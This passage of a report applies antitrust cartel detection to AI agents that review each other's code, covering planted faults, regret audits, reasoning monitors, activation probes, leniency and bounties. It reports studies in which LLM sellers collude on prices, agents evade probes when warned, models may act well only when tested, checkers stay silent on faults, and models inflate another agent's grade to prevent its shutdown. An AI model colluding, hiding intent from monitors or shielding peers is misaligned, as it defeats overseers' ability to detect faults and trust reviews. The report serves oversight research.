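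Accuracy drops when the cases are more varied. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for a program trained and tested on a single cartel, but 70 to 84% across different countries and types of cartel. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) points out that honest bids from firms outside the cartel also distort the pattern in a rigged tender, so screens that use all the bids work less well. One remedy, described by Idowu and colleagues, is to calculate the screens separately for subgroups of bidders.

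### The same screens for reviews

Each of these patterns has a rough equivalent in the records of agents that review each other's work.

| Cartel pattern | Equivalent in reviews | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stay put when costs change | The number of reported faults stays the same when the work gets harder | The checker always lists about five points |
| Prices change suddenly and stay that way | Reports fall after a certain date, or as a pair works together longer | The agents have learned to write better code |
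| Losing bids bunch together | Reviews repeat similar trivial complaints and then approve the change | The changes have only trivial faults |
| Members take turns winning | A approves B's risky changes soon after B approves A's | Both are working on the same easy part |
| A subgroup bids differently from the rest | Approval rates differ by partner | Some partners write better code |

An overseer can partly correct for differences in the quality of agents' work by comparing checkers. Suppose B approves 90% of A's changes but only 75% of everyone else's. If other checkers approve 80% of A's changes and 75% of everyone else's, A's better work accounts for about 5 of the 15 points. The other 10 are leniency that B shows only to A. That leniency could come from partiality rather than a pact, and a blind spot shared by all the checkers would not show up in this comparison.

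Machine-learning screens are harder to transfer because they need confirmed cases to learn from, and no overseer has a collection of confirmed cases of collusion between coding agents. An overseer could tell some agents to collude and train a screen on their reviews, but the screen might then learn to detect instruction-following instead of collusion, as happened with some detectors that read agents' internal states.

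### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 2% of the overseer's 1,000 pairs of agents collude. Her screen catches 80% of the colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 16 of the 20 colluding pairs and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 16 of the 65 flagged pairs are colluding.

The screen still classifies 947 pairs correctly, an accuracy of almost 95%, but a screen that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a screen when collusion is rare, and the procurement figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common cartels were in the data.

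She could make the screen stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of honest pairs and still caught 16 colluding pairs, 16 of about 26 flags would be right. But Huber and Imhof found that as a screen gets stricter, missed cartels increase much faster than false alarms decrease.

It is usually better to give the flagged pairs a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 colluding pairs and only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest ones. The second test needs a different kind of evidence, because two screens that use the same review records would do much worse. A pair that simply writes good code would look suspicious on both.

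### Planted faults

An authority that suspects a cartel has to estimate what prices would have been without it, but an overseer of AI agents can plant a fault in a piece of work and so know what an honest and competent checker should report.

She can also use planted faults to estimate how many real faults the checker leaves unreported. Suppose B reports 12 of 20 planted faults and 30 faults that nobody planted. If B is equally good at reporting both kinds, those 30 are 60% of the real faults, and about 20 went unreported.

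The overseer can test whether B favours A by planting similar faults in changes that carry A's name and in changes that carry a stranger's. If B's true report rates are 50% for A and 80% for strangers, about 40 faults in each group give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At nine cents a review, testing one agent from each of the 65 flagged pairs would cost about $470. She should also show B the same faults in separate sessions to check that it can recognise them.

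A single missed fault is weak evidence of collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had groups of agents decide whether to merge code with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. In 504 runs, they told some of the agents to get the code approved, and those agents succeeded in 316. But honest groups also approved some flawed changes. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, a rule based on votes to approve caught only 15% of the collusive runs.

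Planted faults only work if the checker, B, can't tell them from real ones. If B can recognise them, it can report every planted fault and stay silent about the real ones. The overseer can look for this by comparing B's reporting rate on planted faults with its rate on real faults that later caused failures in use. If B reported 80% of the planted faults but only 40% of the real ones, either the planted faults were too easy or B could tell which they were. The overseer must also make sure that no planted fault goes live if B approves it.

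### Testing agents before use

In 2018 Joseph Harrington proposed that authorities test pricing algorithms before firms use them. As Ballestero (2021) describes the proposal in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, the authority would let the algorithms interact repeatedly in an artificial market and could prohibit them if prices rose above the competitive level.

The tester also has to force a deviation, as Ballestero did with Q-learners that took turns setting prices. A price war followed, and then prices gradually recovered. He ran this test only on sessions that had settled on a fixed price. When production cost nothing, only 56 of 300 sessions did so, and prices in the others kept moving. Forcing an agent to report has the same limitation, because the overseer can only run that test on agents that have settled into staying silent.

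Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners could also miss collusion. Calvano and colleagues' trained sellers lost most of their collusive profit as soon as they had new partners. An overseer who tested B only with unfamiliar partners might conclude that it was honest, even if it colluded with A.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) adapts Harrington's idea to language models that set prices. It proposes certifying an agent based on the prices and profits it achieves, regardless of its stated intentions. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, and each agent would face copies of itself as well as agents known to collude or compete. The certificate would cover one fixed template for the agent's instructions, and further training or a new system prompt would void it.

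The experiments in the paper show why a certificate should cover both prices and profits. In the familiar market where the competitive price is 1.47, two copies of a small DeepSeek model charged 1.67 on average, with a profit gain of 44%. When the researchers told them to avoid collusion, the profit gain fell to 19% but the average price rose to 1.90. The sellers had become worse at pricing, which would have looked like an improvement in a test of profits alone. The same instruction brought GPT-5.4's price down to the competitive level, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

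Sceptics reply that artificial markets are too simple to predict behaviour in real ones. The paper argues that real markets may make collusion easier, because they have stable competitors and predictable seasons. Adding random demand swings of up to 50% to the artificial market left the profit gain about the same. This result answers only part of the objection, since real markets differ in many other ways. The objection matters less for an overseer of AI agents, who can test them on the same kind of work they will do later.

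An agent might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which passed emissions tests by detecting them. It suggests examining a model's internal states to see whether the model has identified the situation as a test. For code reviewers, a simpler precaution is to mix the tests into their ordinary work.

### Retraining one agent alone

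Harrington also suggested that, in the simple market Calvano and colleagues had used, an authority could forbid algorithms to base their prices on a rival's past prices, because they would then be unable to punish the rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tested this rule by giving each of two Q-learners only its own last price. Across 100 simulations, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

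When Courthoud forced one seller to undercut, its rival did nothing, because it couldn't see the cut. The seller that had undercut then punished itself, as it had learned to do, by lowering its price further for a few rounds and losing profit before it returned to the high price.

This seemingly absurd result follows from how the algorithm learns. Suppose the petrol stations each earn 20 a day at the high price. One station undercuts and earns 30, but its learned habit then makes it charge a very low price the next day and earn 5. It has made 35 in two days instead of 40, so undercutting appears less profitable. It could earn 30 every day by undercutting every day, but to discover this it would have to depart from its learned pricing two days in a row. If it picks a random price 1% of the time, the chance of doing so on any two consecutive days is 1 in 10,000.

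These sellers would therefore pass a check of what information their algorithms receive and a check of whether the rival retaliates. Courthoud notes that their behaviour fits Harrington's definition of collusion, which doesn't say who must carry out the punishment. It doesn't fit this report's strict definition for AI agents, because neither seller responds to the other. It is closer to the failures to learn that den Boer and colleagues describe.

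Courthoud's own test retrains one seller while keeping the other's strategy fixed. The retrained seller starts experimenting from scratch, so it has time to find a sequence of prices that exploits its rival. In Courthoud's simulations, it earned more after retraining, both when the sellers saw only their own prices and when they saw each other's. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining made no difference.

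The retraining test can miss collusion because it detects only strategies that a seller could have improved on. In about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, each seller's strategy was already a best response to the other's, so retraining would find nothing better even though the prices were collusive. Finding a better strategy is therefore stronger evidence of poor learning than of a pact, and sellers may be colluding even when retraining finds none.

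Courthoud considers retraining impractical for real firms because it is expensive and every rival would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud also tests a cheaper method that uses only one seller's records. The researcher calculates a better strategy from the seller's past experiments, which show what it earned at each price and what happened next. When the sellers had been colluding, the calculated strategies were more competitive. But the results were noisy, and profits did not rise significantly when the sellers could see each other's prices.

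These obstacles matter less to an overseer, because she runs both agents. She might not need to retrain B. She could tell it to follow various reviewing policies against a fixed copy of A, and see whether any earned B more than its usual policy of staying silent.

### Audits based on regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs only the data a seller collects while setting prices. The audit is based on the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by charging other prices, given what its rivals charged.

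Suppose both petrol stations charge the high price for 100 days. Each earns 2,000, but could have earned 3,000 by charging the low price while its rival kept the high price. Its regret is 10 a day, so it fails the audit. If both charge the low price, neither could have earned more by changing only its own price, so both pass. The calculation ignores how the rival would have responded, so a station can't justify its high price by saying it feared a price war.

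The simplest measure of regret compares the seller's earnings with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. A station that charges the right price on weekdays and too much at weekends could pass this test, because switching to any single price might lose it more on weekdays than it gained at weekends. Calibrated regret is calculated separately for each price charged, so it would show that the station should have charged less at weekends. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that a rival can manipulate an algorithm that passes only the simpler test into charging supracompetitive prices.

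In the original audit, sellers had to try every price from time to time, because the auditor needed to know what other prices would have earned. The 2025 version relaxes this requirement by assuming the highest regret that fits the data. It also notes that an algorithm can pass by overstating its costs. If a station claims to pay more for its petrol than it does, its high price may look like the best available choice.

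An agent can't mislead an overseer about the rewards for reporting, because she sets them, but it might pretend that it can't recognise a fault. Suppose a report earns 3 and B fails to report 50 planted faults. Its regret is 150 if it recognises all of them in separate sessions, but 0 if it recognises none, because it then had nothing to report. The audit's accuracy therefore depends on how well the overseer estimates what B can detect.

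The three tests complement each other because they respond differently to the possible causes of high prices. The table shows what each should find if it works as intended.

| Sellers' behaviour | Force one to undercut | Retrain one alone | Audit its regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pricing | No retaliation | No gain | Low |
| High prices by mistake | No retaliation | Higher profit | High |
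| Self-punishment | The seller lowers its own price further | Higher profit | High |
| A well-learned pact | The rival retaliates | Little or no gain | High |

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which Q-learners can't do. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether this text reliably indicates collusive pricing. In each run, two copies of one model competed for 300 rounds, and all nine models tested faced the same market. Eight of the models also competed in groups of three.

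Lee and Park measured two kinds of faithfulness. For the first, another model listed the influences mentioned in the reasoning, such as a rival's price affecting the seller's own. They compared this list with the influences that statistical tests found in the price records, and scored the match from 0 to 1. For the second, they compared the seller's actual pricing with how often its reasoning sounded cooperative or competitive. On this second measure, 0 means the two agreed. The table shows six of the nine models in the two-seller market.

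| Model | Profit gain | Match between stated and actual influences | Gap between stated and actual intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −30% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, yet it kept them above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned almost as much as a monopolist would, and it wrote openly that it intended to cooperate. Lee and Park found no significant relation between profit gain and the first kind of faithfulness across the nine models, but that is too small a sample to rule one out.

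Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. That is sensible, but they did not test a monitor that reads the reasoning and decides whether the seller is colluding. Faithful reasoning should make collusion easier for such a monitor to detect, and they acknowledge that a regulator who read the Claude models' reasoning could have identified the coordination. The results are mainly evidence against trusting agents whose explanations match their behaviour. The measure of intent is also crude, since it classifies a seller that matches its rival's last price as neutral even if both charge the monopoly price.

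*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tests a monitoring model that reads an agent's reasoning. The researchers picked 50 moments from earlier runs that led to higher profits and 50 that led to lower ones, then calculated the average difference between the agent's internal states in the two groups. Adding this difference while the agent was reasoning made it more collusive, and subtracting it made it more competitive. The profit gain ranged from 1% to 78%, but the monitor's estimate of the chance of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%.

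Six other models did no better as judges. Llama-3.3-70B ranked the sellers in the wrong order, giving the most competitive ones an average suspicion score of 7.6 out of 10 and the most collusive ones 3.2. This is strong evidence that sellers' text can fail to reflect how collusively they price. But the researchers had directly altered the model's internal states, which may have broken a link that normally exists between text and pricing. When they instead told unaltered sellers to collude, the average suspicion score rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

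In the same paper, the profit gain fell from 44% to 28% when the sellers were told that the government was monitoring their behaviour, but did not change when they were told that it was monitoring their thoughts. With 20 runs of each version, even the drop to 28% could be due to chance.

By contrast, sellers whose instructions hinted at cooperation increased their profit gain from 32% to 62% when they were told that the government was monitoring their thoughts, while the judge's estimate of collusion stayed at 36%. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that announcing a monitor will discourage collusion.

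A statement by B that it will overlook A's bug to avoid trouble is important evidence for the overseer, but if she finds no such statement, she still needs to know how B handles planted faults.

### Reading internal states

A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one associated with deception. Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen honest agent. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

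Early results from probes for detecting collusion looked excellent. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes tests by Rose and colleagues in which one agent counted cards at blackjack and secretly signalled to a teammate through ordinary table talk. The best probes scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on four families of models. Claude Sonnet 5, which looked for suspicious behaviour in the conversation alone, flagged every game as collusive, including the honest ones.

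In a November 2026 paper, Mohsin and Rahman explain why such scores can mislead. In earlier tests, researchers had told every colluder to collude, but not the honest agents. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published type of probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing.

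They then trained a better probe, using the refusers as examples of honest agents, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' instructions contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In the code-review task it fell to 0.75. Part of the drop may be because the probe had not been trained on such inputs, but most of its success seems to have come from detecting the extra sentence.

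The timing of the test also matters, because a probe applied after agents have voted has access to the result. In the main task, where committees chose between two options, checking for votes in favour of the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the public discussion before the vote didn't help much either. In 57% of attempts, none of the colluders argued openly for their preferred option, and the best reader that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts with false alarms held to 1%.

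To test whether probes can detect an agent's own decision to collude, the researchers gave all the agents the same invitation to collude and let them choose. A probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 without the instruction, so the decision leaves some trace. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version caught 45% of attempts. If it performed equally well on the overseer's 1,000 pairs, it would catch 9 of the 20 colluding pairs and wrongly flag about 10 honest ones. About half of its flags would be correct, compared with 16 of the screen's 65, but it would miss more than half of the colluding pairs.

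Agents can also make themselves harder to detect. One version of the instruction-reading probe caught 87% of attempts when the agents had no warning, 71% when they were warned that a monitor was reading their internal states, and 55% when the colluders were told to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to evade the monitor, rather than just instructed to as these were, might be better at it.

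A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the overseer can't see them, such as when an attacker has slipped one into an agent's input. It may also detect a goal that an agent acquired in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to pursue a collusive goal without any instruction, and the probe distinguished them from honestly trained agents with a score of 0.995. But at its original alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal states, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

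It is unclear whether probes would detect collusion that agents arrive at by themselves, the kind that matters most for mutual silence. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on records from a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, in which agents that reviewed each other's work had colluded without being told to. The probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing. A simple program that counted words in the agents' messages scored 0.89, because the agents had discussed their collusion openly.

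## Penalties, rewards for reporting and leniency

Detecting collusion deters it only if the colluders then lose something. Competition authorities fine cartels, and most also offer leniency, which spares the first member to report the cartel some or all of its fine. Some regulators also pay bounties. In the United States, insiders who report financial misconduct can receive a share of the fines, which can substantially increase the number of good tips, according to Idowu and colleagues. An overseer could try fines, leniency and bounties on AI agents, although a fine would affect a program differently than it affects a company.

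### Fines and the race to confess

A fine deters a cartel if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the members' gain. *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets* (2019) cites estimates that cartels raise prices by 20 to 30% on average and that a working cartel has roughly a 10% chance of being discovered in any year. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for a cartel that earns its members an extra 1 million a year would have to exceed about 10 million.

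A road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged every contract for more than five years and raised prices by over 30%. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, Switzerland introduced fines in April 2004 with a one-year grace period. The cartel stopped just before that period ended, which saved its members up to 30 million francs in fines. The timing strongly suggests that the fines deterred them and that the law without fines had not.

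Leniency also makes each cartel member fear that another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices. MAN avoided its entire fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. A firm that suspects its partners of planning to confess has a strong reason to confess first, even if it would have preferred the cartel to continue.

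Confessions also expose cartels that statistical screens miss. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) finds that sophisticated cartels can imitate competitive bidding, and notes that many procurement investigations begin with a leniency application or a whistleblower. But informants often know only part of what a cartel did, because they took part in only some of its meetings or projects.

Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to go beyond leniency and pay the first cartel member that hands over hard evidence. He also suggests that the same reasoning applies to collusion between auditors and managers. That case is closer than price fixing to collusion between an AI agent and the agent that monitors it.

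### How well leniency has worked

Leniency produces confessions. Applications for leniency surged after the United States made its programme more generous in 1993. It is harder to tell whether leniency also reduces the number of cartels, because researchers see only the cartels that authorities detect, and those may differ from the rest.

Suppose there are 100 cartels and an authority finds 10% of them each year. Leniency doubles the detection rate, so the authority finds 20 in the first year. Half of the potential cartels then decide that colluding is too risky, and the authority finds 20% of the remaining 50, which is 10 again. Comparing the number of discoveries before and long after the change would show no effect, even though leniency had halved the number of cartels.

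The pattern of cartel discoveries over time is more informative, because better detection should make discoveries rise at first and deterrence should make them fall later. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, applied a model of this kind to all US cartel cases over 20 years and found results consistent with both effects. However, discoveries would also fall if the surviving cartels became better at hiding. Brenner (2009) studied the European Union's first leniency programme and found no evidence that it had made collusion harder, but most of the data came from before the EU strengthened the programme in 2002.

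Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because researchers see every cartel. They generally find that leniency makes cartels rarer, though in some experiments the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

Leniency given too freely can also weaken deterrence. Spagnolo and Marvão warn in *Cartels and Leniency* that an authority may use it to collect many convictions while the reduced fines make cartels less afraid of punishment. Immunity may also go to the worst offenders. FREE Policy Briefs' *Who Cheats on a Cartel Agreement?* (2015) summarises research by Marvão in which the first firm to report tended to be the cartel's leader in US cases and a repeat offender in EU cases.

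An overseer of AI agents can avoid the biased sample by planting known faults in the agents' work. She can then measure how often the agents fail to report those faults, even in pairs that never confess, and compare pairs that were offered leniency with pairs that were not.

### Audits and immunity in the worked example

In the earlier reporting example, an agent gains 1 by cutting a corner and 3 by reporting the other agent, and receives a penalty of 10 when the other reports it. The agents can sustain silence if the discount factor δ is at least 0.75, and the penalty doesn't affect this threshold.

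Random outside audits change that. Suppose an audit catches a silent pair with probability 0.05 in each round, both agents lose 10, and they then resume their silence. A round of silence is now worth

1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

to each agent. An agent that breaks the pact cuts a corner and reports the other in the same round. The audit may still catch its own cut corner, so it earns 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5, and nothing afterwards because both then work honestly. Silence holds if

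0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.5,

which means that 1 − δ can be at most 1/7, so δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

If the overseer also grants immunity to the agent that reports, that agent no longer risks a penalty for its own cut corner, so breaking the pact is worth 4. The condition becomes 0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, so δ must be at least 0.875. If the overseer instead doubles the audit probability to 0.1, a round of silence is worth 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, and the agents gain nothing from the pact, however patient they are.

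The last column of the table shows the smallest reward for reporting that would break a pact between agents with δ = 0.9.

| Arrangement | Value of a round of silence | Value of breaking the pact | δ needed for silence | Reward that breaks the pact at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | Above 9 |
| Audits at 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.86 | Above 4.5 |
| Audits at 0.05 and immunity | 0.5 | 4 | 0.875 | Above 4 |
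| Audits at 0.1 | 0 | 3 | No δ below 1 is enough | Any |

Immunity makes little difference here because reporting the other agent doesn't draw attention to the reporter, whereas in a real cartel it does. Suppose a report prompts the overseer to review both agents' past work. Without immunity, the agent that reports gains 4 and loses 10, so it stays silent however impatient it is. With immunity, it keeps the 4, and the threshold is 0.875 as before. Immunity matters most when reporting the pact would also expose the reporter.

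The overseer has to limit immunity to the first agent to report. If both agents could report each other and stay immune, each would earn 1 + 3 = 4 in every round, more than by staying silent. When only the first is immune, the pair gains 2 from cutting corners and 3 from the reward but loses 10 to the penalty, for a total of −5.

The reward has an upper limit for the same reason. If it were above 8, the pair could take turns reporting each other and do better than by working honestly. For agents with δ at 0.9, the reward needed to break a pact is above that limit without audits, but audits reduce the reward needed to a safe level.

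### When penalties make the checker stop looking

The audits in this example happen at a fixed rate, whatever the auditor expects to find. A checker that chooses when to audit may behave differently. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, models a worker and a checker, which it calls the "solver" and the "auditor". The worker has an incentive to hand in convincing but wrong answers. The checker earns a reward for catching one, loses some reward with every audit and is penalized for false alarms.

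The worker is indifferent between honesty and cheating when the expected penalty equals the temptation. The checker is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the expected reward just covers the expected costs. Together these conditions give the equilibrium:

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

share of answers audited = temptation to cheat / worker's loss when caught

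Suppose the temptation is 1 and a worker loses 10 when caught. The checker gains 3 for a catch, loses 0.5 for each audit and loses 1 for a false alarm. The checker then audits 10% of answers, and 62.5% of answers are honest. If the overseer doubles the worker's penalty to 20, audits fall to 5%, but the share of honest answers stays at 62.5% because the worker's penalty doesn't appear in the first formula. To get more honest work, the overseer has to increase the checker's reward. Raising it from 3 to 9 per catch increases the honest share to 85%.

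This happens because a harsher penalty initially makes the worker more honest, so the checker finds fewer faults and has less reason to look. When it looks less, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Agents that learn gradually may never settle at the equilibrium, because their learning does not generally lead them there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that the overseer keep changing the rewards as the agents adapt, to try to hold them near a non-equilibrium point where the worker is honest and the checker seldom needs to audit.

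The experiment used two copies of a small Qwen coding model, one as the worker and one as the checker. The worker wrote a Python program or declined the task. The checker wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or stayed silent. After each stage of training, a control program measured the results on separate tasks and chose the next rewards from eight options. It chose options that had recently worked well more often, but kept trying the others.

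The worker handed in wrong code, which the study calls hallucination, on 28.6% of tasks, down from 61.9%. The best alternative, which used one fixed set of rewards, ended at 59.8%, so the adaptive rewards produced 52% less wrong code than it did. On a separate benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with a simpler fixed reward. The worker achieved this partly by declining more tasks, and on that benchmark it solved fewer problems overall. But it tended to decline tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 86% of the validation tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all validation tasks. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

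The fixed rewards produced the failure that the model predicts. As the worker improved, the checker had too little to gain from looking for mistakes, and midway through training it stayed silent on 99.7% of submissions. Most of the worker's mistakes then went unreported.

This silence wasn't collusion, because the checker submitted no work that the worker could go easy on in return. The experiment changed the agents' incentives but didn't test whether they could agree to collude.

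Agarwal and colleagues also propose a form of random review, which they did not test. A judge would examine every answer the checker flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Neither agent would know which answers were in the sample, and both could lose reward if the judge found an unreported error. As with the fixed audits in the reporting example, a checker couldn't reduce the number of random reviews by staying silent.

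### Penalties in simulated markets

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, added a penalty to Q-learning. Two platforms, such as rival games consoles, each set one price for buyers and one for sellers, and users valued a platform more if others had joined it. Without the penalty, the platforms' profit gain was above 70% in two versions of this market. The penalty applied whenever a platform's price was above the two platforms' average. A moderate penalty cut the profit gain to about 30%, the level found when users didn't care who else joined. Stronger penalties could push profits below the competitive benchmark.

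The penalty doesn't apply when both platforms charge the same high price, because neither is above the average. It probably works by charging whichever platform raises its price first. These platforms valued the next round at only 5% of the current one, so the prospect of retaliation would have had little effect on them. Some of the high prices may have been failures to learn, so the result is weak evidence that the penalty can break a pact.

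An overseer could easily make the same mistake. If she penalised checkers for reporting fewer faults than average, she would penalise no one in a group where every checker stayed silent. She needs a standard that doesn't depend on the checkers' reports, such as the number of faults she planted.

The approach in *Institutional AI* is closer to how an antitrust authority treats a cartel. Its market has two products, and two language-model firms can collude by each taking over one of them. The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three regimes.

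The first regime had no rules. In the second, the instructions banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms. In the third, a simple program monitored the firms' output and applied published sanctions. It began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could then suspend the firm. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. Each round, both firms saw their own status and each other's.

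| Regime | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Published sanctions | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The ban made no reliable difference. Under it, pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms even colluded more than without it.

The sanctions worked in all six combinations of models, but the threat alone was seldom enough. The program had to act at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, and it imposed 427 fines in total. The size of the effect should be treated with some caution, because the program punished market concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. The firms could have learned to keep both measures low while coordinating in some other way. The notices also advised firms under review to spread their output across both products. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would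 have shown how much the fines contributed.

### What a penalty means to a model

A company tries to avoid fines because they take money from its owners. The firms in this experiment responded to fines because their instructions were to maximise profit. Agarwal and colleagues' agents responded because training made rewarded behaviour more likely, which the researchers stress is all they mean by "incentive". A coding agent with neither such an instruction nor such training may not respond to losing 10 points.

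Some sanctions work even if the agent is indifferent to them, because they make collusion harder rather than less attractive. Idowu and colleagues suggest cutting off an agent's messages, shared memory or tools, shortening how far ahead it can plan, or excluding it from the system for a time. These measures may also make the agent worse at its job.

Very harsh penalties could backfire. In the peer-preservation experiments, models inflated another agent's grade when a low one would have shut it down. A checker might similarly withhold a report that would get a worker replaced, because it favors the worker, and its discount factor would not predict this. A smaller penalty combined with more frequent audits can deter just as well. A silent agent loses 1 on average whether the penalty is 10 with probability 0.1 or 100 with probability 0.01.

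### False reports

Bounties also reward agents for inventing faults. Suppose an accepted report earns 3 and the overseer mistakenly accepts one false report in ten. Each invented fault then earns 0.3 on average, and a fast agent could produce thousands. If the overseer deducts 1 for every report she rejects, an invented fault loses 0.6 on average. But the deduction would also discourage honest agents from reporting faults they are unsure about. Even if she accepts every true report, an agent that sees a one-in-ten chance that a fault is real loses 0.24 on average by reporting it. The overseer would still want that report if the fault could destroy a database.

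She can reduce the problem by asking for evidence she can check easily, such as a failing test. Idowu and colleagues worry that an AI agent's report may instead rest on internal representations that nobody can verify, and that checking false alarms could overwhelm the system.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for handling such reports. An agent would normally send its report through an authorised internal channel. If that failed or the matter was urgent, the agent could report to an independent auditor or a regulator. The institution would check whether the agent had access to the information and whether reliable evidence contradicted its claim. It would also replace the agent's name with a pseudonym and log every attempt to look up the real one. The rules are for agents that report on the company that made them, and the paper considers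 reporting on other agents the hardest case to justify. Still, the screening steps would suit a bounty scheme for checkers.

Even a truthful agent may stay silent to avoid retaliation. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms. The authority guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays out only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. If the promise is credible, the sellers return to competition and the authority never has to pay. An overseer could similarly promise to restore any standing that B loses if A reviews it more harshly after B's report. She would have to tell retaliation from deserved criticism, which planted faults would help her do.

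### Shared blame and copied agents

Idowu and colleagues also point out that it may be impossible to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion. The audits in the worked example avoid part of this problem by penalising both agents for an unreported fault. This would sometimes penalise honest agents too. If an honest pair leaves a fault unreported in a tenth of its rounds, each agent loses 0.05 per round on average, compared with 0.5 for a silent pair, so the penalties still favour honesty.

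Penalties are harder to enforce when agents can be copied. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that changes a sanctioned model slightly and releases it under a new name with a clean record. An overseer who starts all the agents herself can keep track of them, but a penalty recorded against one copy won't influence the next unless the next copy reads the record or the penalty changes the model they share. Future penalties also deter an agent less if it expects the overseer to replace it soon.

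Bounties and leniency rely on each agent putting its own result first. If an agent values a copy's losses as much as its own, it counts a report that earns it 3 and makes the copy lose 10 as a net loss of 7, and immunity doesn't change this. It would report only for a reward above 10, but any reward above 8 already lets the pair profit by taking turns reporting each other. Audits avoid this conflict because they penalise both copies. At an audit probability of 0.1, silence is worth nothing to such a pair either.

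## Changing who checks whom, what agents can see and who can intervene

Rewards and penalties leave the same agents checking each other, but an overseer can also change who checks whom, what agents can see and who can intervene. She has more freedom to do this than a competition authority has in a market. To punish sellers for fixing prices, an authority generally has to prove that they agreed to do it. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that antitrust law has no mechanism for dealing with it.

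Courts sometimes infer an agreement from how firms use shared software. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that had used the same pricing platform. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels gave the platform current non-public data, understood that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. Two petrol stations that only watch each other's price boards do none of these things. The ruling only lets the case proceed, and in a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

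The European Union may have a way around the requirement. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that new European Commission guidelines allow cases against firms that coordinate tacitly if together they dominate a market. Such cases have been rare. Legislators can also ban a practice, but a federal court has blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) describes the ruling as a constitutional complication for such laws.

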